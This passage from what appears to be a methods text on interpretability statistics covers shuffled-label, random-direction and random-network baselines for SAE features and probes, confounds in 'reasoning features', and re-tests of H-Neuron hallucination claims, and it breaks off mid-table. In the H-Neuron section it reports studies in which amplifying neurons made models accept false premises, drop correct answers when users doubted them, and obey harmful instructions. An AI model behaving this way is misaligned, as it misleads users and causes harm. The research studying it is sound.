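Researchers often compare selected units with random ones, as Gao and colleagues did with their hallucination neurons. On the prompts used for selection, this comparison favours the selected units even when no unit is related to the label. If all 16,384 features are null and the team has 100 prompts per class, a random feature has an average absolute d of about 0.11, while the best feature has a d of about 0.56. The gap is wider for sets. Summing the top 20 features gives an AUROC of about 0.93, while summing 20 random ones, each with the sign that fits the labels better, gives about 0.64.

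Random features are a valid but weak baseline on held-out prompts. Most features in a general-purpose dictionary have nothing to do with medicine, so beating a random set shows only that the selection found some signal.

### Rerunning the selection with shuffled labels

A fairer baseline for the best of 16,384 features is the best of 16,384 features under labels that carry no information. The team shuffles the labels of its 200 prompts, reruns the whole selection and records the top score. After $B$ shuffles it computes

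$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

where $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the top score with the real labels and $T_b$ is the top score in shuffle $b$. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which argues for tests of this kind throughout the field, uses the same formula.

Suppose the top feature has a d of 0.66, and the best feature reaches 0.66 or more in 2 of 99 shuffles. The p-value is then (2 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.03. A test with no correction for the search would have given about 0.0000015. The formula works because, if no feature is related to the label, the real labelling is one of 100 random labellings and has a 3% chance of ranking in the top three. Shuffling also doesn't change the activations, so rare features, heavy tails and near-duplicates affect the shuffled scores the same way they affect the real one.

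With $B$ shuffles, the p-value cannot fall below $1/(B+1)$, however high the real score is. This minimum is 0.05 with 19 shuffles, 0.01 with 99 and 0.001 with 999. The team already searches all 16,384 features in each shuffle, so the p-value needs no further correction for the number of features.

The number of possible labellings can set a higher minimum for the p-value. If the prompts come from ten templates, five per class, the team has to shuffle the labels of whole templates. There are only 252 ways to do that, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/252, or about 0.004.

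Each run must repeat every step that used the labels, including the choice of layer and penalty. Anyone who picks features by reading examples must not know which labels are real.

### Random directions, runners-up and matched units

Shuffling the labels tests whether the features are related to the label at all. To find out whether the SAE's dictionary helped, the team can draw 16,384 random directions, project the activations onto them, and select 20 by the same rule.

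Random directions can separate the classes surprisingly well, because almost any direction overlaps a little with the one that separates them best. Suppose the best direction has a d of 4. If the activations vary equally in all 2,304 dimensions, the best of 16,384 random directions will have a true d of about 0.33. If nearly all the variation lies in 100 dimensions, it will have a true d of about 1.5. These associations are real, so they would hold up on new prompts. A feature with a held-out d of 1.2 would therefore be far better than the best random direction in the first case, but worse than it in the second.

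The runners-up, such as the features ranked 21st to 40th, are a good baseline for claims that the information is specifically in the top 20, because they also ranked near the top in a search through thousands. The comparison needs held-out prompts, since even if every feature were null, the top 20 would average a d of 0.47 on the selection prompts and the next 20 would average 0.41. If the runners-up predict the label equally well on new prompts, the cut at 20 was arbitrary.

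Ablation and steering also need controls that are about as active as the selected features. Suppose the selected features fire on 30% of medical prompts and a typical feature fires on 1%. Ablating 20 typical features would leave at least 80% of the prompts unaffected, so almost any set of more active features would have a larger effect. The team should pair each selected feature with one from the same layer that fires about as often on these prompts and contributes a vector of similar length. For steering, the control should be another vector of the same length, added at the same layer.

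### Control tasks for probes

Researchers who trained probes on language models faced a related problem before SAEs became popular. A probe might identify parts of speech accurately because the activations represent grammar, or because the probe has memorised which tag each word takes. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that maps "walk" to "verb" without using the word's role in the sentence.

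Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a baseline for this. The researcher assigns each distinct word a random tag, relabels the whole corpus with those tags, and trains the same kind of probe on them. The difference in accuracy is called selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}$$

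This control, unlike a shuffle of individual examples, gives a word such as "walk" the same random tag everywhere, so the pattern carries over to new text. A probe that can memorise words will therefore score well on held-out sentences. Hewitt and Liang found that on part-of-speech tagging, simple linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

They assumed that only the probe could learn a random task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenged this after its method, which probes a model through prompts, scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real one. This small gap made the method the least selective of those compared, which contradicted the paper's other results. Activations identify the word, so they also contain the information needed to look up its random tag, and a high control score is therefore not solely due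 to the probe.

Researchers can adapt a control task to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning would succeed when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control gave every activation at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels within each position, which kept the differences in success rate between positions but removed any other link between activations and labels. All 50 main probes beat this second control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model. The control probes reused the penalty tuned for the real labels, which may have disadvantaged them slightly, but probably not enough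 to explain these gaps.

A control rules out only the shortcut it preserves. For example, a probe that detects the word "dose" would easily beat shuffled labels on the team's prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore goes too far when it takes high selectivity to mean that the activations genuinely encode the property.

### Randomly initialised language models

A baseline can also replace the language model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on untrained versions of the same models. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each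 input token. They also used Pythia's weights from before training.

They scored the features by automated interpretability. A language model reads passages where a feature fires and writes a description, and a model then uses the description to predict where the feature fires in other text. They mainly used a scoring method called fuzzing, in which the model judges whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones where the feature fires. With 100 features per SAE, the scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped. The scores differed more in small models. They fell to near chance only in a control where each occurrence of a token got a fresh random vector, so that the model could not recognise repeated words.

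That control suggests an explanation that one commenter also gave in the discussion thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. A random network still carries information about which token it received, so an SAE can learn features that fire on a single token, and "fires on this word" is the easiest kind of description to write and check. The same commenter noted that the random-network examples in the paper's appendix were all single-token features. Another commenter blamed the evaluation method and expected features from random networks to be much worse. The thread also includes a quote from Bricken and colleagues, who had tried random weights in 2023 and could not interpret the features that were not tied to single tokens.

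Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if features become more abstract, but not in random models. The features of trained and random models therefore differ, but the average interpretability score barely reflects the difference.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the same baseline to probes. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions because they had not corrected for multiple comparisons. The paper compares BERT, a trained language model, with 100 randomly initialised copies on a film-review sentiment task. Probes on every layer of BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the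 random copies, although later layers showed an upward trend. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers were distinguishable from those on the random copies.

A test on Pythia-160M gave a more favourable result. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, and probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training had added some information about location, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

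The paper proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate by stating what they are estimating, reporting its uncertainty, and testing it against named alternatives. Besides shuffled labels and random networks, the alternatives could include partly trained models and random rotations of the activations. A rotation suits claims about neurons because it keeps all the information available to a linear probe but removes any special role for individual neurons. Most of these tests take little compute for probes. For SAE features, each random network needs its own SAE, so even a p-value of 0.05 would require training 19 extra SAEs.

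### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. Each SAE had 73,728 features and used activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B. These are results for BatchTopK SAEs, which keep only the largest activations across a batch of tokens:

| Version | What stays random | Probing accuracy, one feature | Causal editing score |
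|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | nothing | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | the direction each feature adds | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | each decoder direction stays within a cosine of 0.8 of its random start | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | the direction that determines when each feature fires, apart from its threshold | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The causal editing test changes feature values so that, for example, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language Parisians speak. The best partly random version scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE.

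Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines "match" trained SAEs, but the headline figures use the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline was best on every test. Across three layers and models, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons, even with only three seeds each.

The baselines are also only partly random. With a frozen decoder, the encoder still learns when each feature should fire, and probing uses only that. A soft-frozen direction can move by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction that was initially at right angles to it.

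Of the three baselines, the frozen encoder is the closest to selecting from random directions by the same rule. Its probing accuracy is 0.64, and guessing would give 0.50, so its advantage over guessing is over 60% of the trained SAE's. A single feature picked from a huge dictionary can therefore predict a label fairly well even if the SAE hasn't learned that concept.

They also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When the features fired at very different rates, as in real models, three of four SAE types recovered only 7–9% of them while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent, so SAEs are likely to miss rare concepts. When every feature fired equally often, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none. TopK also did best on the more realistic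 artificial data in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026).

Korznikov and colleagues say their results criticize how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, also concludes that the field needs better benchmarks, but defends probing to some extent. On artificial data, SAEs with higher one-feature probing scores tended to match the true features better, with rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.70.

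Chanin also measured how much scores vary when researchers evaluate the same SAE again with a different seed. A difference between two single scores is reliable only if it is at least about 0.035 on one-feature probing, or 0.016 on interpretability. If those thresholds carry over to Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs, the probing gap of 0.03 is too small to detect reliably with a single evaluation, but the interpretability gap of 0.03 is probably real.

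### Noise in automated interpretability scores

An SAE's average interpretability score is much more reliable than the score of any one feature. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch et al., 2026) rescored the same features after changing the text corpus, the random draw of example passages, the model that writes the descriptions, or the wording of the descriptions. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variance than the type of SAE did, on all four scoring methods and both models tested. In one case the draw of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variance, and the type of SAE for less than 7%.

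They measured reliability as the share of variance that comes from lasting differences between features. Across random draws on Pythia-160M, this share was 0.35 for fuzzing, 0.18 for detection (judging whether whole passages activate the feature), and about zero for the other two methods. For most methods, the ten best features from two draws overlapped about as much as expected by chance. Reliability can also be low because the features are all about equally interpretable, but in either case the ranking means little.

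This matters if the team uses these scores to pick the 20 most interpretable of 50 candidates. With a reliability of 0.18, a feature that scores 0.20 above average on one draw should score only about 0.04 above average on the next. The team should average several draws before ranking the features, then report scores from new draws. This noise affects Heap and colleagues' conclusion less, because it is based on averages over 100 features.

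### What a tie with the baseline refutes

A tie with a baseline weakens the evidence for a claim but doesn't show that the claim is false. For example, partly random SAEs can have interpretable features, so a high interpretability score is poor evidence that feature 9,041 reflects something the SAE learned. A nonsignificant difference isn't necessarily a tie, so the team should report a confidence interval for the difference.

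Each baseline bears on a different claim:

| Baseline | Claim that a tie leaves unsupported |
|---|---|
| Whole selection with shuffled labels | the features are associated with the label |
| Random directions, same selection rule | the SAE's dictionary made the signal easier to find |
| Runners-up | the information sits in these 20 features specifically |
| Units matched on layer, frequency and norm | ablating or steering these features has a special effect |
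| Randomly initialised language model | the language model learned what the features detect |

A feature that responds to the word "dose" could beat the first four baselines. An SAE trained on a random network provides a partial check, because it may also contain a "dose" feature that separates the prompts equally well. But if the trained model's feature responds to many related medical words, it could beat that baseline too without responding to requests for advice.

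## Telling the concept apart from what accompanies it

Ranking by d favors any feature that separates the two sets of prompts, whatever the reason. Suppose the word "dose" appears in 60% of the medical prompts and 5% of the others, and one feature fires only on that word, at a fixed strength. Its d is 1.45. Another feature responds imperfectly to requests for medical advice, firing on 50% of the medical prompts and 2% of the others. Its d is 1.31, so the "dose" feature ranks higher.

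Testing on held-out prompts from the same web forum will not change this order. But if "dose" appears in half of the requests and half of the other texts, d for the word feature drops to zero.

### When "good reasoning" partly means a finished answer

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) describe a real confounded contrast in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. They took solutions that a model had written during reinforcement learning, where each solution gets a numerical reward. They labelled 1,000 high-reward solutions as good reasoning and 1,000 low-reward ones as bad, and trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the model's activations.

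Across all the features, the two classes overlapped almost completely. Their silhouette score, which is near 0 for overlapping groups and near 1 for well-separated ones, was 0.005. It rose to 0.79 after the researchers kept only the features that separated the classes, an increase they acknowledge came from the selection itself.

They then looked for other differences between the classes. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the good solutions and 69% of the bad ones, and the median good solution was 2.7 times as long. A classifier given only a solution's length, whether it had a boxed answer and whether its reasoning section was complete had an AUROC of 0.70. A classifier that used only counts of words and phrases reached 0.75 on held-out text.

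Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly detect complete solutions. Their evidence for completeness is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because the 0.70 has an uncertainty of ±0.20. The word-count classifier also did almost as well after they removed digits and answer formatting, so the classes must differ in other ways too. Still, either classifier is enough to show that a feature's ability to separate these solutions is poor evidence that it represents reasoning quality. A team can run the same check on its prompts in minutes, before looking at any activations.

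### A test of supposed reasoning features

Many language models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, and several groups have looked for the features behind this reasoning. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin and colleagues (2025) picked features that fire selectively on a list of reasoning words. Others compared written-out reasoning with different text to find them. Ma and colleagues tested how reliable such comparisons are.

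They took 1,000 excerpts of written-out reasoning and 1,000 of general text, each at most 64 tokens long, and ranked the features by d. They did this with two reasoning datasets, one of hard mathematics problems and one of general questions. They ran 22 configurations, varying the model, layer, dataset and ranking score, and kept up to 100 features in each.

In the 14 main configurations, the top 100 features had a mean d between 0.68 and 1.04. With 1,000 texts per class, the best null feature would reach only about 0.18, so these features do separate the two kinds of text, but it is unclear what they respond to. In the two Gemma 3 models, the lists from the two reasoning datasets shared only 11 to 32 of their 100 features, although a feature for reasoning in general should be on both lists.

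Ma and colleagues require a genuine reasoning feature to fire on reasoning and much less on other text, to ignore words that merely accompany reasoning, and to keep firing when someone rewords the reasoning. To test the second requirement, they found the tokens that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. They tried eight ways of doing this, such as putting three tokens at the start or scattering them through the text, and classed the feature by its largest response. These are the totals for the 14 main configurations:

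| Largest rise in activation | Share of 1,400 features |
|---|---|
| Large (d of at least 0.8) | 44% |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 12% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 18% |
| Negligible or not significant | 26% |

The share with at least a small response ranged from 45% to 90% across these configurations. The other eight extend the range to 43–96%.

For the features that did not respond, Ma and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to search for counterexamples. The model was given a feature's top tokens and examples and proposed what the feature detects. It then wrote five texts that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and paraphrased five reasoning passages in ways meant to avoid activating it. This was repeated for up to ten rounds, stopping once there were three successes of each kind. The model then assessed whether the feature was genuine.

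None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations passed. One feature, for example, detected the phrase "First, I need to". It fired on a passage about finding a suitcase at an airport but not on reasoning that described the same kind of plan impersonally.

Ma and colleagues ran a small steering test, which they treat as supplementary, on three features from one model. They added each feature's direction at twice its maximum activation and measured accuracy on two benchmarks. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. On 30 competition mathematics problems, it fell from 26.7% to 20.0% and 10.0% with two of the features and stayed the same with the third. In a lay summary, they describe the results as "little effect", but two of the three features greatly reduced accuracy on GPQA. Steering this strong may simply have disrupted the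 model, so the test provides little evidence either way about reasoning.

### Why a sparsity penalty favours simple cues

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why SAEs might learn cues instead of reasoning. They model the activations on a reasoning text as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue such as the word "wait". The random vector $g$ stands for everything that varies between one piece of reasoning and another. It has an average squared length of 1, spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. The SAE has one feature for each of the $k$ directions, which are at right angles to one another and form the columns of $W$. It chooses the activations $z$ that minimise

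$$\|h - Wz\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

Because the directions are at right angles, each activation has its own simple solution. The penalty moves it towards zero by $\lambda/2$, or all the way to zero if it started closer than that. The cue keeps $a - \lambda/2$. The rest of the vector consists of $k-1$ components with a typical size of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$, so with more directions, more of them fall below the cutoff. The expected squared size of what remains of them is at most

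$$b^2\,\frac{2\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. If $a$ and $b$ are 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the cue keeps 56% of its squared size. The variable part keeps about 42% if it covers four directions, but only 0.2% if it covers 100.

The theorem assumes that the cue is the only direction reasoning texts share. If passages in which a model backtracks also shared a direction for backtracking itself, the penalty would preserve that direction just as well as the cue. The theorem therefore shows how an SAE could miss reasoning that has no simple signature, but not whether reasoning lacks one. Ma and colleagues present the theorem only as motivation for their experiments.

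### The falsification test judged by its own standard

Classifying each feature by the strongest of eight injections is also a form of selection, but chance explains little of the results. With 500 texts in each group, d has a standard error of 0.063. If no injection had any effect, the largest of eight d values would average about 0.09, and fewer than 1% of features would reach 0.2.

The cutoffs are a bigger concern. A feature with a d of 0.9 between reasoning and ordinary text counts as weakly "token-driven" if an injection raises its activation by a d of 0.3, even though the inserted words account for only part of the original difference. Such a feature is not tested on paraphrases. Ma and colleagues also report no control in which they inserted other words, so some of the response may come from disrupting the text.

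The search for counterexamples could reject a good feature. It allows up to 50 attempts to find each kind of error and requires three of each. Suppose a feature wrongly fires on 10% of the texts without reasoning and misses 10% of the paraphrases. If the attempts are independent, the search will find at least three errors of each kind about 79% of the time.

Most features failed quickly. Ma and colleagues give search statistics for 153 features, and 75% of those searches ended within two rounds. A feature with 10% error rates would fail that quickly only about 0.5% of the time, so repeated searching can't explain most of the failures. However, these error rates are for texts written to fool the feature, and a feature's errors on ordinary text could be much rarer.

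Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. One text "without reasoning" describes someone working out which board is the bottom of a bookshelf. One supposed paraphrase states only that generative AI is advancing rapidly, while the original passage described how the writer was deciding what to discuss. A feature for planning should fire on the bookshelf text and not on the statement about AI. Other counterexamples are convincing, such as a paraphrase that still divides nine cookies among three friends. Ma and colleagues report no human check of the counterexamples, and the same language model wrote them and gave the final verdict.

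### Looking for a positive control

A score of 0 out of 248 means little unless a real reasoning feature would pass the test. Ma and colleagues had no such positive control, because there is no agreed example of one. Using an easier concept as the control would not always help. For example, a good feature for French text would fail the injection test, because inserting French words makes part of the text French.

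The closest thing to a positive control is *Beyond Token Scale*, in which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens, so that a feature describes a passage instead of a single token. They then looked for features for five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking, which they define as revising an earlier choice after an obstacle or new information.

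For each kind, a language model wrote 500 passages. Wang and colleagues used 400 to choose a feature and held out the other 100. They set each feature's cutoff so that it fired on at most 5% of 208 ordinary documents. After the features and cutoffs were fixed, a language model wrote two new versions of every held-out passage, one that kept the reasoning without the cue words and one that kept cue words without the reasoning. Reviewers who could not see the features' scores rejected faulty versions.

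The backtracking feature from one chunk-level SAE detected 66% of the passages without cue words. The features from two token-level SAEs detected under 5%, no better than their false alarm rate on ordinary text. So a single feature can often detect backtracking without its usual vocabulary. Yet this feature would probably fail the test that Ma and colleagues used, because it misses a third of the passages and a search would soon find three that it misses. The detection rate is more informative than a verdict of genuine or not genuine.

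The comparison favours the chunk-level SAEs. The rewriting removed standard cue words and the words that had activated the token-level features, but not the words that activated the chunk-level feature. That feature might depend on other vocabulary, such as words for obstacles. The passages without reasoning also deliberately included the token-level features' trigger words.

Backtracking is also the one result of five that Wang and colleagues emphasise. Their overall score averages the detection rate when cue words are absent and the rejection rate when only cue words are present, so a feature that never fires would score 50%. Several chunk-level SAEs trained with a mixed objective scored between 59% and 64%.

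### The case for reasoning features

Ma and colleagues recount that several groups steered features chosen by contrast and found that models then reasoned at greater length and with more confidence. Supporters of reasoning features can cite these results, but Ma and colleagues argue that a feature for the word "wait" could have the same effect without representing any reasoning. Steering it makes the model more likely to write "Wait", and the model then continues as it has learned to do after that word.

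This reply is plausible, but it implies that the feature helps control whether the model reconsiders. A feature can respond only to a word and still affect how the model reasons, so the two sides are partly defending different claims. Galichin and colleagues chose features by their response to reasoning words, so sensitivity to those words is expected. This sensitivity weakens the case for describing the features as detectors of reasoning, but it does not refute the steering results.

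More recent work has the same ambiguity. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (*Thinking vs. NoThinking*, 2026) suppressed three features in a model trained to reason, but only while the model was writing its reasoning. The model became worse at formatting mathematics and final answers. Suppressing one of the features also made its text longer and more repetitive, with more phrases about its own thinking. Cheng and colleagues infer that reasoning and formatting share features.

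Cheng and colleagues chose these three features for their high total activation, not because they were specific to reasoning, so the result needs a comparison with equally active features that have no apparent link to reasoning. They also compare reasoning with direct answers using a separate SAE for each. The two SAEs were trained on different amounts of data with different settings, so some of the differences in activation between the two modes may come from the SAEs.

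### One neuron with three labels

Mislabelling can also happen without any contrast, when a researcher names a unit from the texts that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that the name can depend on which texts the researcher searches. In questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and bags.

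To see how common this was, the researchers showed two annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in the activations, or random sentences. The annotators knew which dataset each set came from but not whether its sentences were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, 82% of those from random directions and 14% of the random ones. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

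Bolukbasi and colleagues give two main explanations. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the activation space, so the furthest sentences in one dataset can have nothing in common with those in another. A clear pattern in a unit's top examples is therefore weak evidence about what the unit does elsewhere.

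The experiment used whole-sentence activations in BERT, and SAE features may be less prone to the problem because they are usually inactive. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that promote one specific next token should also be less affected, and that its top examples came from at least two parts of a varied text collection. But pooling sources helps only if more than one contributes top examples, so it is safer to list the top examples for each source separately and check whether one description fits them all.

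### Features that miss examples of their own pattern

Top examples show when a feature fires, but not when it fails to fire. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines a feature's sensitivity as the share of new texts, similar to its examples, that activate it. For each feature, a language model saw 15 examples and wrote ten similar texts. The model received no description of the feature, so a poor description could not affect the result.

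They sampled 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million and kept the 2,061 that fired often enough and still fired on shortened examples. Of these, 1,347 had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Among those, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. With only ten texts per feature, some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would fire on five or fewer of the ten about 15% of the time, but almost never on two or fewer. The filter probably also removed many unreliable features, so the problem may be more common than these counts suggest. Average sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs.

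This study had the controls that the reasoning study lacked, and they showed that the generated texts were fair tests. Human judges compared texts with a feature's examples without knowing where the texts came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. They rated every text written for an unrelated feature as weakly related or unrelated.

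High sensitivity does not show that a feature has the right name. A feature for "dose" would score well because texts that resemble its examples would contain the word. To find a description that is too broad, the team needs texts that resemble the examples but should not activate the feature. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) choose these close negatives by their similarity to the feature's examples. Random text is too easy a test because it rarely mentions medicine, so "medical vocabulary" and "requests for medical advice" would both seem to fit.

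### Testing the medical-advice feature

The team can separate the request from its vocabulary by writing four kinds of text:

| | Medical vocabulary | Everyday wording |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for medical advice | asks what dose of a painkiller is safe | asks whether to worry about feeling dizzy all week |
| Does not ask | a pharmacy invoice | an email that moves a meeting |

The texts in both rows should have similar lengths and numbers of question marks, so some texts in the second row should ask about other things. The team should also train a word-count classifier to predict which of these texts ask for advice. If it does well on held-out texts, the team has missed a cue and should rewrite the texts.

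Let $r_{11}$ be the share of requests with medical vocabulary on which the feature fires, $r_{10}$ the share of requests in everyday wording, and $r_{01}$ and $r_{00}$ the same shares for texts that do not ask for advice. The effects of the request and of the vocabulary are

$$E_{\text{request}} = \frac{(r_{11} - r_{01}) + (r_{10} - r_{00})}{2}, \qquad E_{\text{words}} = \frac{(r_{11} - r_{10}) + (r_{01} - r_{00})}{2}$$

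If feature 9,041 fires on 62% of the requests with medical vocabulary, 6% of those in everyday wording, 58% of the invoices and similar texts, and 4% of the rest, the presence of a request raises the firing rate by 3 percentage points on average, and medical vocabulary raises it by 55. The team should call it a feature for medical vocabulary. It may still be useful for flagging medical questions on the forum, where requests and medical vocabulary usually occur together.

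The team should repeat the test with text from another source, such as emails to a clinic, and with paraphrases of requests that activated the feature. People who cannot see the activations should check that each paraphrase still asks for the same advice and that each close negative asks for none. As a positive control, the team should run the same test on any feature or probe it already knows handles the four kinds of text correctly.

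The team should finalize all of these texts, and the activation level that counts as firing, before running any of the texts through the model, and then report the result for every text. The margin of error for the firing rate is up to 14 percentage points with 50 texts of one kind, and up to 7 with 200.

A language model can still search for counterexamples using feedback from the feature, as in the reasoning study, but the team should treat what it finds as hypotheses about what the feature detects. To test a hypothesis, the language model can write a new batch of texts without seeing any activations. The failure rate on that batch estimates the rate for texts of that kind, regardless of how long the search ran.

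## The hallucination-neuron claim and its two re-tests

In December 2025, Gao and colleagues reported that under 0.1% of a language model's neurons are enough to predict when it will state something false. They named these H-Neurons and argued that the same neurons also make a model too eager to satisfy the user. Two groups re-tested the claim in 2026, and their results look contradictory. One found that detectors built from such neurons failed on new subjects, while the other found that they still worked.

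### How the original study picked its neurons

Gao and colleagues measured each neuron's share of its layer's output with a score called CETT. If neuron $j$ has activation $z_j$ and output weights $w_j$, and $h$ is the vector that the whole MLP adds at that token, then

$$\mathrm{CETT}_j = \frac{|z_j|\,\|w_j\|}{\|h\|}$$

A neuron that adds a vector of length 1 to an output of length 20 scores 0.05. The score doesn't depend on the sign of the activation, so activations of 2 and −2 count the same.

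The training data came from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The model answered each question ten times, and the training set used 1,000 questions that it got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time without refusing. GPT-4o marked the tokens that stated the answer. Each neuron's CETT was averaged over those tokens and, separately, over the rest of the response.

They then trained an L1 probe to separate the answer tokens of wrong responses from everything else, including the answer tokens of right responses. This makes the probe less likely to pick neurons that are active whenever the model gives an answer. (One equation in the paper reverses the labels for right and wrong answers, presumably by mistake.) The H-Neurons are those with positive weights, meaning that more activity predicts a wrong answer. Gemma 3 4B had about 35 of them among its 348,160 neurons,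 and Llama-3.1-8B had about nine.

They chose the L1 penalty that maximised the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out data and the model's TriviaQA performance with the selected neurons suppressed. This favoured neurons that the model could lose without getting worse at trivia. If a later test found that suppressing them left trivia performance intact, that would be partly a result of how they were selected.

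### What the original tests found

They tested the TriviaQA probe on four sets of questions: more TriviaQA, questions from the general-knowledge set NQ-Open, biomedical questions from BioASQ, and a set they called NonExist, about invented things such as a made-up medicine. Half the responses in each test were false, so guessing would score 50%. The baseline was a probe trained on the same number of random neurons, shown here in brackets after the accuracy of the H-Neuron probe:

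| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | NonExist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
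| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

The H-Neurons did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B on invented entities, where they scored 43.1%, worse than both random neurons and guessing. This contradicts the paper's claim that H-Neurons won "across all models and evaluation settings".

NonExist may also be an easier test than it seems. A truthful response to a question about an invented medicine has to decline or challenge the question, so a probe can do well just by distinguishing answers from refusals. In Mistral-7B, even random neurons reached 80.9% on it.

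Selection bias explains little of the detection result, because the tests used new responses. Nguyen's *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons* describes an independent replication on Gemma 3 4B that selected 38 neurons. According to its results page, *Gemma 3 4B Results Ledger*, the original sampling method makes it hard to keep training questions out of the test set. Accuracy was 77.7% when the test set included some training questions and 76.5% on 780 questions with no overlap, so the overlap added only about one percentage point.

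To find out what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. They measured how often the model accepted a false premise, followed misleading text in the prompt, dropped a correct answer when the user doubted it, or obeyed a harmful instruction. These rates generally rose with the factor, by an average of about 3.0 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. Among the exceptions, Gemma-3-4B at first dropped more correct answers and then fewer as the factor increased.

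The scaling results include no comparison with random neurons, so they can't show that these neurons in particular were responsible. All four tests measure what the paper calls over-compliance, not whether the model answers ordinary factual questions more accurately when the neurons are suppressed.

### Six domains and five models

In April 2026, Vaddi and Vaddi tested whether the detectors work across subjects. They took 1,000 questions from each of six datasets, trained an L1 probe on each dataset, and tested every probe on all six. Across five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, the average AUROC was 0.783 within a dataset and 0.563 across datasets. The gap ranged from 0.160 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.294 in Phi-3.5-mini.

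They conclude that different domains involve different hallucination neurons. But the task and the form of the answer changed along with the subject:

| Domain | Task | Form of answer | AUROC within the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
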